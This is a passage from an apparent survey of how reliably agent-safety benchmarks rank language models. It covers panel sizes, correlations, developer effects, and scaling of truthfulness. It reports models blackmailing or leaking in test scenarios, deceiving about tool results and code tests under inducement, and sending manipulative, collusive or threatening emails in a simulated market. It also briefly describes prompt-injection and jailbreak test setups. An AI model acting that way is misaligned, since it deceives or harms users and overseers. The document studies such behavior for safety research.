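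R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record, and changing the panel cannot fix this flaw because it comes from the formula. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable answers scored lower. Llama 3.1 8B, which recognised only 4% of the harmless records, has an F1 of about 0.70, practically the same as that of o3-mini, which recognised 97% of them.

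Wang and colleagues therefore use specificity, the share of harmless records that a model labels harmless, for most comparisons. Specificity has the opposite weakness, since a model that labels every record harmless would score a perfect 1. They also report balanced accuracy, the average of specificity and the share of unsafe records that the model catches.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads. For example, a user might ask for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews is actually an order to book an appointment. The score leaves out invalid outputs, such as garbled tool calls, which matters most for weak models. Llama 3.1 8B gave valid outputs in only 116 of the audit's 300 cases. It resisted 32% of the attacks in those 116 cases, but across all 300 its score could range from 12% to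 74%, depending on how the invalid outputs are counted.

In *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), the malicious request comes from the user. One task is to use simulated tools to find a passport forger on the dark web and email an order. A model earns partial credit for each step it gets right, and the audit's safety score is 1 minus the average credit. A model that tries to order the passport and fails therefore looks as safe as one that refuses. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that among models in the same family that do not refuse, the more capable ones get higher harm scores.

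The audit measures capability by averaging each model's standardised scores on MMLU (exam questions) and GPQA (science questions), both of which also appear in *Safetywashing*. The team ran both tests itself under one protocol. The tests measure knowledge, not skill at planning or using tools, so models with the same capability score may differ considerably as agents.

Three more tests served as outside checks. The first counts how many of 40 retail tasks a model completes. The second puts the model in fictional scenarios where it can blackmail someone or leak information, and scores how often it avoids doing so over 100 decisions. The third sends it 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three published jailbreak templates. For all the safety scores, higher means safer.

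### The trade-off among seven models

The rank correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64 with seven models in the panel and +0.02 with 18. Wang and colleagues at first interpreted the seven-model result as a trade-off developers would face between the two. Such a trade-off might arise if a model trained to be very cautious refused harmful tasks but also flagged harmless records as dangerous.

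Seven models are too few to distinguish a trade-off from chance. If two rankings of seven models are unrelated, Spearman's correlation is still at least 0.64 in absolute value about 14% of the time, and at least 0.5 about 27% of the time. When the audit's team drew random sets of seven from its 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

A more deliberate choice of models can also change the sign of the correlation. The 18 models come from eight developers, and it would seem reasonable to pick either the strongest or the weakest model from each, as measured by GPQA. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation is +0.38 for the strongest models and −0.19 for the weakest, even though the two panels share four models from developers that have only one each.

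When two rankings are unrelated, the standard error of Spearman's correlation is about 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of independent models. That is 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.16 for 40. With 18 models, a moderate correlation of 0.4 could easily go undetected, so the +0.02 correlation doesn't show that the two scores are unrelated either.

### Leaving out one developer at a time

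The formula assumes that every model is independent, although six of OpenAI's models may behave similarly in many ways. A simple check is to remove each developer's models in turn and recompute the correlation. For R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety, the correlation then ranges from −0.22 to +0.39.

The published scores reproduce both ends of that range. Leaving out OpenAI's six models gives a correlation of −0.22, and leaving out Meta's three gives +0.39. Two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, rank first and third for safety on AgentHarm because they completed few harmful tasks. They also have the two lowest specificities in the panel, 0.04 and 0.11, because they labelled nearly every record unsafe. Much of the evidence for a trade-off thus comes from one model family, and the 8B model may have scored well on AgentHarm partly because it wasn't capable of completing the tasks.

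Other correlations change little when any one developer's models are deleted. R-Judge balanced accuracy correlates with MMLU at +0.71, and the correlation stays between +0.66 and +0.82, so no single developer is responsible for it. The correlation between InjecAgent and AgentHarm is −0.33 and stays between −0.51 and −0.23. It is negative whichever developer is missing, but it could still be a coincidence, because unrelated rankings of 19 models would produce a correlation that large about one time in six.

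Resampling shows more directly how much a correlation could vary by chance. The usual bootstrap draws models at random from the panel, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the panel, then recomputes the correlation. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form an interval. Because models from the same developer may be related, one can draw whole developers instead. If OpenAI is drawn twice, all its models count twice, and if it isn't drawn, all of them are left out. This usually widens the interval. After adjusting for capability, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and success at the retail tasks is −0.23, with an interval of −0.79 to +0.23 when developers are resampled. The interval is rough because there are only eight or nine developers to draw from, and Wang and colleagues present it as a description of their panel, not as a formal test.

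### Correlations that shrank, and one that grew

The audit records what happened to several other correlations as the panel grew.

| Correlation | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18) |
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | +0.85 (9) | +0.16 (20) |
| R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail or leaking, adjusted for capability | +0.41 (18) | +0.23 (25) |
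| Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
| Capability and jailbreak safety | +0.08 (21) | +0.34 (41) |

Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop from 0.85 to 0.16 than for the disappearance of the trade-off. If the true correlation were 0.16, a random set of nine models would very rarely give 0.85. But the first nine models were not a random set, and the team could look at many pairs of scores and notice the largest correlation. The team also replaced the developers' published MMLU results with its own measurements, which may have contributed to the drop. Someone who saw only the first nine models could have concluded that R-Judge specificity measured little more than general knowledge.

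That conclusion would also have depended on the metric. On the panel of 20, MMLU's correlation is +0.16 with specificity but +0.71 with balanced accuracy, although both metrics are calculated from the same answers. More knowledgeable models are better overall at telling unsafe records from harmless ones, but not much less prone to false alarms.

The correlation of −0.44 means more capable models tended to blackmail or leak more often. That would be alarming if it held in general, so in July 2026 the team expanded the panel to check, adding models in two stages to reach 41 from 12 developers. One of the 41 gave too many truncated answers in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, so this correlation covers the other 40.

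The correlation was +0.54 among the six models of the first stage and +0.01 among the 13 of the second. It was +0.07 for all 19 together and −0.16 for the old and new models combined. Before the second stage, the team recorded a prediction that this last figure would be between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The figure was within the predicted range, but its interval, from −0.54 to +0.22, includes −0.44.

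The data do not establish that the relation weakened. The combined panel contains the original 21 models, so the team used a bootstrap that accounts for the overlap. The estimated change in the correlation is +0.27, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.78. The original correlation was also uncertain, with an interval from −0.85 to +0.09. At most, the first panel suggested a moderately strong relation and the larger one gives it less support.

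A different mix of developers doesn't seem to explain the change in the correlation. When Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the larger pool, with the same number from each developer as before, the median correlation was −0.17, almost the same as for the whole pool. Newer models may behave differently from older ones, but the team does not claim to have shown this.

Selection probably explains part of the pattern in the table. Researchers follow up correlations that look large, and in a small panel these are often large partly by luck. Such correlations tend to shrink towards zero as more data are added. The one correlation in the table that grew had started at +0.08, too small to stand out. Its rise is uncertain, since the interval for the change runs from −0.14 to +0.69.

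The team acknowledges that the analyses were exploratory and does not call any of them preregistered. It wrote down rules before each stage, but it had already seen the earlier results, and no independent party timestamped the notes. This weakens the case for citing the final numbers as confirmed, but the record of changes is more useful than a single polished correlation would have been.

### Inside each developer's models

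With 41 models, six developers had at least four each, enough to calculate a correlation within each developer but too few to estimate it reliably. Models are grouped by developer rather than by family, so one group can contain models from several generations.

| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking | Capability and jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
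| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | 30 | −0.14 | +0.26 |

At face value, OpenAI's and Anthropic's more capable models are better at both resisting jailbreaks and avoiding misconduct, Mistral's are worse at both, and Alibaba's are better at resisting jailbreaks but worse at avoiding misconduct. If these differences are real, a customer can't use a single number to predict how safe a developer's more capable model will be, and the averages of −0.14 and +0.26 don't describe any of the six developers.

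However, some of these differences may be due to chance. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even if capability and safety were unrelated, a correlation of −1 or +1 would occur one time in 12, and one of at least 0.4 in size three times in four. The figures for Meta and Google therefore contain almost no information, and even Mistral's −1.00 is weaker evidence than it looks. None of the 12 correlations would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Some groups also cover a narrow range of capability, which makes any trend harder to see.

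The evidence that developers differ at similar capability is stronger. Wang and colleagues took the 33 models from the seven developers with at least three models each, removed the part of each safety ranking that capability could predict, and measured how much of the remaining variation was between developers. Their effect size would be about 0 if developers differed no more than random groups of models, and 1 if all the remaining variation were between developers. It is 0.34 for avoiding blackmail or leaking and 0.57 for jailbreak safety. Leaving out any one developer gives values between 0.27 and 0.39 for the first and between 0.41 and 0.69 for the second.

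OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have similar capability scores, but they avoided blackmail and leaking in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions, respectively. For these three models, the developer's name is a better guide to this behavior than the capability score. The comparison does not show what the developers did differently, and models with equal MMLU and GPQA scores may still differ in their ability to carry out a scheme.

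### AgentHarm and jailbreak safety

AgentHarm and the jailbreak test are the most strongly related pair of safety tests in the audit. To adjust for capability, the team ranked the models on each test, subtracted the part of each ranking that a linear fit on capability rank predicted, and correlated the remainders. The correlation was +0.72 across 19 models. Random shuffles of the remainders produced a correlation that strong about once in 2,000 tries.

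Resampling the eight developers gives an interval for the correlation from +0.17 to +0.97. A positive relation is well supported in this panel, but it could be anything from slight to almost perfect. Two further models could not complete AgentHarm. Whatever scores they are assigned, the correlation stays between +0.46 and +0.78, but if both were very safe, the interval from resampling developers would include zero.

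Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so the agreement is reassuring but not surprising. It means AgentHarm measures something that carries over to other prompts and another scoring method. It doesn't make AgentHarm a general safety test, because its correlation with avoiding blackmail or leaking is only +0.13 after the same adjustment. The team also did not run AgentHarm on the 19 added models, so this correlation, unlike the others, has not been checked on them. Developers differ so much in jailbreak resistance that the +0.72 could come largely from differences between them. An engineer could not infer from it that a training change that improves one score would improve the other.

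For the same 20 models in the first panel, capability correlated at +0.60 with success at the retail tasks and at −0.41 with avoiding blackmail or leaking. The gap of about 1 has an interval from 0.49 to 1.48, and it stayed above 0.9 when the team left out any one developer. But the added models did not attempt the retail tasks, so the team could not recheck the gap in the larger panel. The negative correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking also looked much weaker there.

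The broader finding that these benchmarks can't replace one another doesn't depend on correlations. A company that picks the top model on one benchmark may get one of the worst on another. Llama 3.1 8B is the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm but has the lowest specificity on R-Judge. GPT-4.1 nano is the best at resisting planted instructions on InjecAgent but ranks in the bottom third on AgentHarm.

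Other panels support this. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compares 12 newer models on four agent benchmarks. Grok 4.20 had the worst score on AgentHarm and the best on AgentDojo, which, like InjecAgent, tests whether models follow planted instructions. Kendall's W, which measures the overall agreement of the rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10, whereas four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25. Part of the disagreement is artificial, because ten of the 11 models included in that figure never fell for an InjecAgent attack, so InjecAgent couldn't rank those ten against each other.

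In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a larger panel of 53 models from 31 families and resampled whole families to compute their intervals. Across 56 capability and safety benchmarks, they found that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often correlate only weakly. Small panels therefore don't fully explain why safety benchmarks disagree.

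### At least ten models

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, recommend using at least ten models, and preferably more, to measure whether two benchmarks agree. When they repeatedly drew small random sets of models, the standard deviation of the resulting correlations approached 0.25. The correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models they included.

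The advice is sensible, and following it would have excluded the −0.64 from seven models and the +0.85 from nine. But ten is a low minimum. With ten independent models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The benchmarks that Perlitz and colleagues studied also mostly agree with one another, and strong correlations vary less from sample to sample than weak ones. Safety researchers often want to know whether a correlation is slightly positive, slightly negative or zero, and this takes far more models. Estimating a correlation near zero to within 0.2 on either side requires roughly 97 independent models.

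*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) cites the ten-model advice and uses 15 models to compare ways of measuring how persuasive a model is. It puts the standard error of a correlation near zero at 0.27, and says this is precise enough to tell strong agreement from little or none. That is a fair use of a panel of this size, but the panel could not support a claim that a correlation had moved from −0.2 to +0.1.

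Correlations can depend on which models are in the panel as well as how many there are. Perlitz and colleagues, the source of the figure of ten models, also ask for random selection across sizes, architectures and training methods. When the audit had 18 models, removing one developer's models could still change the sign of a correlation. The audit had 21 models when it found the −0.44 correlation.

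A varied panel also introduces the range effect, which matters to someone choosing between good models. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks agree less about models with neighbouring ranks than about models drawn from the whole range, and they suggest reporting agreement separately for narrow and wide ranges. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 13 models tested under several benchmarks and scoring methods. The ranks of the six most stable models had standard deviations of at most 0.78 places, compared with 1.30 to 2.57 for the other seven, which were nearer the middle.

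For a question about one developer, the sample size is the number of that developer's models in the panel. The six developers in the audit's within-developer comparison had 30 models in total, but meeting the ten-model minimum for each would require 60.

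## Differences between developers in jailbreak resistance and misconduct

In the 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks, a model's developer was sometimes a better predictor of its behavior than its capability score. Some researchers conclude that training must explain the difference if one developer's models are about equally safe at every size, while models of the same size from different developers vary in safety. That is plausible, but training involves many choices, and comparing developers doesn't show which of them matters.

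### Size and family in HarmBench

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) drew this conclusion in *HarmBench* from 2023 models, which are far behind today's. They used 18 attack methods to try to get harmful help from 33 models, some with added defenses. The attack success rate is the percentage of attempts in which the model does the harmful thing or clearly tries to. For most requests, a clumsy attempt counts as much as a competent one, so a weak model doesn't score as safer just because it does the task badly.

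Six families in the panel contain more than one size. The table shows published attack success rates on 200 self-contained harmful requests, averaged over the ten attacks that all 14 models in these families faced, with lower rates being safer.

| Family | 7 billion parameters | 13–14 billion | 70–72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 3.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Qwen | 40.4% | 37.4% | 35.3% |
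| Baichuan 2 | 43.0% | 50.3% | – |
| Vicuna | 54.9% | 49.2% | – |
| Koala | 59.6% | 56.9% | – |
| Orca 2 | 62.2% | 60.4% | – |

Averages for models in the same family differ by at most 7 percentage points, while those for 7-billion-parameter models range from 4% to 62%. Family accounts for 99% of the variance in these averages, or 93% without Llama 2. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within families, and concluded that training data and procedures are "far more important" than size. They noted one exception, which is that the largest models reproduced copyrighted text more often, probably because smaller models can't do it.

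Size can't explain the differences between these families, since every family has a model with 7 billion parameters. Larger models also weren't reliably more resistant to jailbreaks, so a customer who upgrades for that reason may not benefit.

The evidence about size is weaker. Four of the six families have only two sizes, and the larger is less than twice the size of the smaller. Only Llama 2 and Qwen reach 70 billion parameters, and Llama 2's rate was already so low at 7 billion that a larger model had little room to improve. A developer that trained each model until it passed the same internal test would produce similar rates at every size, even if size mattered.

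The judgment "far more important" also depends partly on which models were evaluated. Their safety training ranges from none to several rounds of attack and repair. If all six developers had copied Meta's safety training for Llama 2, the model families would have differed much less, even though that training would have worked just as well.

### Which part of the training?

Vicuna and Orca 2 can be compared with Llama 2 Chat more fairly than most models can, because all three were built on Meta's Llama 2 base models. Attacks succeeded about half the time or more against the Vicuna and Orca 2 families, but only 4% of the time against Llama 2 Chat. Pretraining data and architecture can't explain this difference, so the cause is almost certainly the fine-tuning, or possibly the system prompts.

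But the fine-tuning differed in nearly every respect. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat against several rounds of attacks written by people. Vicuna's developers used conversations from other companies' chatbots, and Orca 2's developers did not explicitly consider safety. We can't tell from the success rates whether Meta's models resist jailbreaks because of the human-written attacks, the rest of the safety data or the training method.

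The amount of safety work doesn't fully explain the differences either. Baichuan 2's developer filtered the pretraining data, ran its own attacks on the model and used reinforcement learning to reward harmlessness. Attacks on Baichuan 2 still succeeded 43% to 50% of the time. They succeeded less often against Qwen, for which Mazeika and colleagues mention only safety labels in the training data.

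With closed models, the difference may come from filters rather than training. Anthropic and Google put filters around Claude and Gemini that outside researchers couldn't switch off, so the low jailbreak success rates against Claude measure the model and its filter together.

*HarmBench* provides more direct evidence that training matters. It fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B while repeatedly attacking it and teaching it to refuse. The resulting model's closest counterpart is Zephyr 7B, which was built from the same base model with much the same code. On the average used in the table above, attacks succeeded 77% of the time against Zephyr and 29% against the new model. Zephyr also went through preference training for helpfulness, so the match isn't perfect, but the two models have far more in common than Llama 2 Chat and Koala do.

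The improvement varied widely by attack. The attack used in training had a success rate of zero, compared with 90.5% against Zephyr. An attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request had a success rate of 57.5%, compared with 70% against Zephyr. A family average over many attacks hides this kind of difference.

### Size with and without adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues varied size and training separately. Most of their results come from Pythia, a family of ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers trained every size on the same public data with a consistent architecture, so the models differ in little except size. The team also used Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters, though these models' training is less transparent.

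The researchers fine-tuned each model as a classifier, for tasks such as spam detection, and then added short strings of text designed to make it give wrong answers. They counted only answers that had been right before the attack, so a model couldn't look vulnerable just because it was bad at the task.

In models without safety training, the effect of size on resistance to attack depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model more than 50 times as large as another was easier to attack. On picking the longer of two words, size made no difference. Size helped Qwen2.5 on some tasks but not others.

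The team then trained the classifiers against attacks, adding 200 newly attacked examples in each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because they use more on each example. The larger models that started out more robust stayed ahead, but their lead did not grow.

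Larger models were also better at resisting slightly altered attacks. After training on attacks that placed a string at the end of the text, the large Pythia models resisted most attacks that placed it slightly earlier, while the small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size reliably resisted a string at the very beginning.

So the effect of size depends on the training, and neither matters more in general. The flat trends with size in *HarmBench* may therefore not hold for models with other safety training. Howe and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Instruct, which Alibaba fine-tuned for users, resisted attacks on its refusals better at every step up in size. They attribute this to its safety training, which seems likely, but they didn't train a matching set of models without it, and most of their controlled results concern classifiers, not chatbots.

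### Does a strong family effect point to post-training?

Several later studies measure how much of the variance in a safety score lies between model families and use the result to infer what causes that variance. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models play 100 characters and answer a 30-item moral questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. They asked each question ten times per character. They define moral robustness as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the repeated answers, so it is high when a model playing a given character answers consistently. Moral susceptibility is how much the answers differ from one character to another.

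Robustness ranged from about 3 for the Grok models to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Model family explained 96% of the variance in log robustness, and model size had no consistent effect. Costa and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on post-training, meaning everything a developer does after pretraining.

The differences between model families are convincing. Family still explains 89% of the variance without the two Claude models, which are far ahead of the rest. But models in the same family typically share much of their pretraining as well as their post-training, so this result can't separate the effects of the two.

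The Claude models also share a provider. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and measured robustness rises steeply as temperature falls. If one company's servers applied that setting differently, the result would look like a trait of its models. Costa and colleagues suggest that Claude's lead may come from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise its own answers against written principles. They rightly present this as a conjecture, because Claude models have many other things in common.

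Their argument about susceptibility is weaker. Model family explained 54% of the variance in susceptibility, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.137), and they infer that it comes mainly from pretraining. But a non-significant result with 15 models doesn't show that families are equally susceptible. Even if they were, that would not show pretraining to be the main cause, because pretraining also differs between developers.

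*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that Llama models broke safety rules often even at 70 billion parameters, and attributes this to their training data and alignment. But when it fits a multilevel model to results from the same models, with size and release date included, the estimated variance between families falls to zero. The paper interprets this to mean that size and recency explain most of the difference between families, but calls the result only suggestive because there were just four families. Also, if a developer improves its safety training with each release, adjusting for release date removes some of the effect of that training.

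### How chance inflates the family share

A family share of 54% sounds large, but in a small panel much of it can be chance. A family's average is calculated from its own models, so it always fits them better than the average of the whole panel does. In the extreme case of one model per family, family "explains" 100% of the variance. If N models from k families differ only at random, the expected share is

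(k − 1) / (N − 1)

For the role-play study this is 5/14, or 36%. Five of its six families have only two models each. A common correction is

adjusted share = 1 − (1 − η²)(N − 1) / (N − k)

where η² is the unadjusted share. It leaves robustness at 94% but cuts susceptibility from 54% to 28%.

Testing only a few models can also hide differences between model families. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti et al., 2026) studied 13 models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Of the 2,583 emails the models sent one another, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models.

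In Li and colleagues' study, misconduct rates varied more among models from the same developer than between developers. The average rates were 15.2% for Anthropic's five models, 11.9% for Google's four and 11.2% for OpenAI's three. The standard deviation of these three averages is 2.17 points, while the average standard deviation within each developer's models is 10.04 points. They conclude that the developer is not the main factor in how misconduct varies.

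That is correct as a description of these models. Family accounts for about 4% of the variance, less than the 18% expected by chance. But with so few models, chance alone would typically spread the averages of three identical families by about 5 points. The data are therefore also compatible with substantial differences between families. A 95% confidence interval for Anthropic's average minus OpenAI's runs from about −14 to +22 points.

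Some of the spread within families is also noise. One model sent only 21 emails and another sent 469. If a model's true rate is 12.6%, a sample of 21 emails has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, even if the emails are independent.

Li and colleagues found that the odds of a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high when the other party had recently sent one, so a model's rate may depend partly on which competitors it faced.

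Capability didn't predict misconduct in this simulation. The rank correlation between the two was −0.07, but with only 12 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5.

### One family, several versions and tasks

A family's apparent influence also depends on which of its versions a study includes and which behavior it measures. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models for deception on 1,532 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a neutral version and a version that adds an inducement to deceive, such as a reward for finishing. A model has to report honestly on what its tools returned in the tool-use tasks, and on its changes and tests in the coding tasks. In the long workflows, it has to keep its records truthful as the facts change.

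Three developers have more than one model in the panel. Anthropic has three, and OpenAI and DeepSeek have two each. The table, calculated from the published rates, shows how much of the variance in these models' deception rates under inducement is between developers.

| Task | All seven models | Without Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 73% | 98% |
| Coding | 41% | 87% |
| Long workflows | 56% | 61% |
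| Expected by chance | 33% | 40% |

In coding, leaving out Claude Haiku 4.5 raises the family share from close to chance to 87%. Haiku deceived in 28% of the induced coding tasks, compared with 68% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 64% for Claude Opus 5. It is from an earlier generation and lacks the high reasoning-effort setting that the team used for the other models. A researcher who evaluated only the newer models would therefore find a dominant family effect, but would find little sign of one if they included Haiku as another Claude model.

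In the long workflows, the main gap is between two OpenAI models, GPT 5.6-Terra, which deceived in 85% of induced tasks, and GPT 5.6-Sol, which deceived in 48%.

Model family also explains a smaller share of the variance when a study adds another source of variation. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) evaluated 34 models under six deployment conditions. Family accounted for 9% of the variance in accuracy, 8% in high-risk errors and 17% in dangerous overconfidence, while deployment condition accounted for 43%, 45% and 38%. Excluding the variance due to deployment condition raises the family shares to 16%, 15% and 27% for the same models. According to the paper, its design doesn't isolate the effects of alignment method, family or size.

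Studies of capability have the same issue. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) repeated its analysis on several samples of models and attributed between 14% and 34% of the differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to the developer, depending on the sample.

A difference between developers is more interesting when their models are equally capable. Xu and colleagues compared models' deception rates with their scores on separate capability benchmarks for similar work. In tool use, more capable models generally deceived less when given an inducement. In coding, they tended to deceive slightly more. In the long workflows, so many rates were near 100% that the comparison is not very informative.

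Models with similar capability scores could still behave very differently. GLM 5.3-Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored about as well as GPT 5.6-Sol on the benchmark for long workflows, but deceived in 94% of the induced tasks, compared with 48% for Sol. Differences in training may explain this, but no one developer's training stands out as more honest. Claude Sonnet 5 deceived less often than DeepSeek V4-Pro in the induced tool-use tasks (36% compared with 81%), but more often in the coding tasks (68% compared with 22%). Looking at only one of these task types would suggest a different answer about whether Anthropic's or DeepSeek's training produces more honest models.

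## Truthfulness and emergent misalignment at different model sizes

Even within one model family, a trend with size can change direction depending on which sizes a researcher evaluates. Changing the range of sizes usually makes a correlation stronger or weaker, but it can also reverse the sign if the relationship is curved.

### TruthfulQA since 2021

The best-known example is the benchmark *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which tested four long-obsolete model families on 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

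Lin and colleagues suggested that larger models are better at imitating human text, including its misconceptions. To test whether odd phrasing was the cause instead, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on those questions.

| GPT-3 size (parameters) | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
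| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

Part of the decline comes from the definition of truthfulness, which gives full credit for "No comment". In all four families, the largest model gave more answers that were both truthful and informative than the smallest did. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where a model can't avoid the question, so evasive answers don't explain the whole decline.

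The choice of questions mattered too. Lin and colleagues selected 437 of them by discarding any candidate that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. On the other 380, that model's average truth score was 0.284, slightly better than the 6.7-billion-parameter model's 0.258.

Later models did not all follow the trend. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports results for DeepMind's Gopher family. On the multiple-choice version with the original prompt, accuracy rose from 22.5% at 1.4 billion parameters to 25.3% at 7.1 billion and 27.3% at 280 billion. Guessing would give 22.6%, so even the largest model was not much better than chance. With ten example questions in the prompt, the largest model reached 43.7%, while the two smaller models stayed near chance.

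Lin and colleagues added results for Gopher, Anthropic's models and OpenAI's InstructGPT. In all three, scores improved with size among the largest models. The Anthropic result is the most informative because one training choice reversed the trend within a single developer's models. Anthropic had used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it always had a certain prompt, in this case one that encourages honesty. Without that step, its larger models were again less truthful.

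By 2024, the 2021 trend had reversed across the market. In the *Safetywashing* panels, more capable models tended to score higher on TruthfulQA, among both chat and base models.

An earlier competition, which tested models of up to 280 billion parameters, identified eleven other tasks on which larger models did worse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the same tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters. Performance kept falling with size on only four of the eleven. On six it fell and then rose, and on the last it rose throughout.

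### A critical size for truthfulness

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, tries to locate the turning point. The study covers 63 base models from 16 families and compares TruthfulQA with HellaSwag, the passage-continuation test. For two neighbouring sizes in a family, Amin defines the local coupling as

coupling = change in TruthfulQA score / change in HellaSwag score

A coupling of −0.2 means that the TruthfulQA score falls by 0.2 points for each point gained on HellaSwag. Amin reports that in 14 families the coupling is negative at small sizes and positive at large ones, and calls the size where it crosses zero the critical size. In the other two families, Microsoft's Phi and Google's Gemma, the coupling is not negative at any size tested.

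| Family | Models | Critical size (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 8 | 0.12 |
| Cerebras | 6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-Neo | 4 | 1.3 |
| BLOOM | 6 | 1.7 |
| Pythia | 8 | 3.5 |
| Falcon | 3 | 7.0 |

The critical size varies about 60-fold across these six families. If that is right, a panel of models between 1 and 3 billion parameters could show truthfulness rising with size in one family and falling in another.

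The figures for individual families don't fit this account well. Across all eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the correlation between the two benchmarks is −0.989. The two largest models are well above the supposed critical size, yet the typical distance from the falling line is only about 15% of the spread in TruthfulQA scores, which leaves little room for a rise among the largest models. The 95% interval for Pythia's critical size runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters. Its upper end is above the largest model, so the coupling may not change sign within the family.

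An independent test of the same eight models also shows little sign of a positive phase. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) evaluated each model at eight points during training. Scores on both multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA fell with model size and with further training, and fell faster during training in larger models. Michaelov and Bergen's straight-line regression could miss a slight upturn at the end, but they describe the pattern as a clear decline.

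Amin reports a correlation of −0.43 between OPT's two scores, even though OPT's critical size is that of its smallest model, which should put nearly the whole family in the positive phase. For GPT-Neo the correlation is −0.98, although the critical size is 1.3 billion parameters. In Lin and colleagues' data on GPT-Neo and its relative GPT-J, the share of truthful answers fell from 40.0% at 2.7 billion parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion, the largest drop in the family.

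There are also too few models to support a change of sign in every family. A change of sign requires two couplings, and two couplings require three model sizes. The nine families other than Phi, which has four models, and the six in the table have 24 models in total, so at least one of the nine has no more than two models.

### How noisy is a coupling?

The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI illustrate the calculation. From the 1-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion-parameter model, the HellaSwag score rises by 13.9 points and the TruthfulQA score stays at 31.1%, so the coupling is 0 / 13.9 = 0. Amin treats this as independent confirmation of the transition, but it is one number from two models, and it is neither negative nor positive. Amin also used OLMo's scores to calibrate the formula that predicts where the transition occurs, so OLMo can't be used to test that formula.

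TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so a score of 31.1% has a standard error of

√(0.311 × 0.689 / 817) = 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. If the errors of the two models are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval of about ±4.5 points. Dividing by 13.9 gives a coupling between −0.32 and +0.32, even if HellaSwag has no error. Amin counts anything below −0.1 as negative and anything above +0.1 as positive, so OLMo could belong to either phase.

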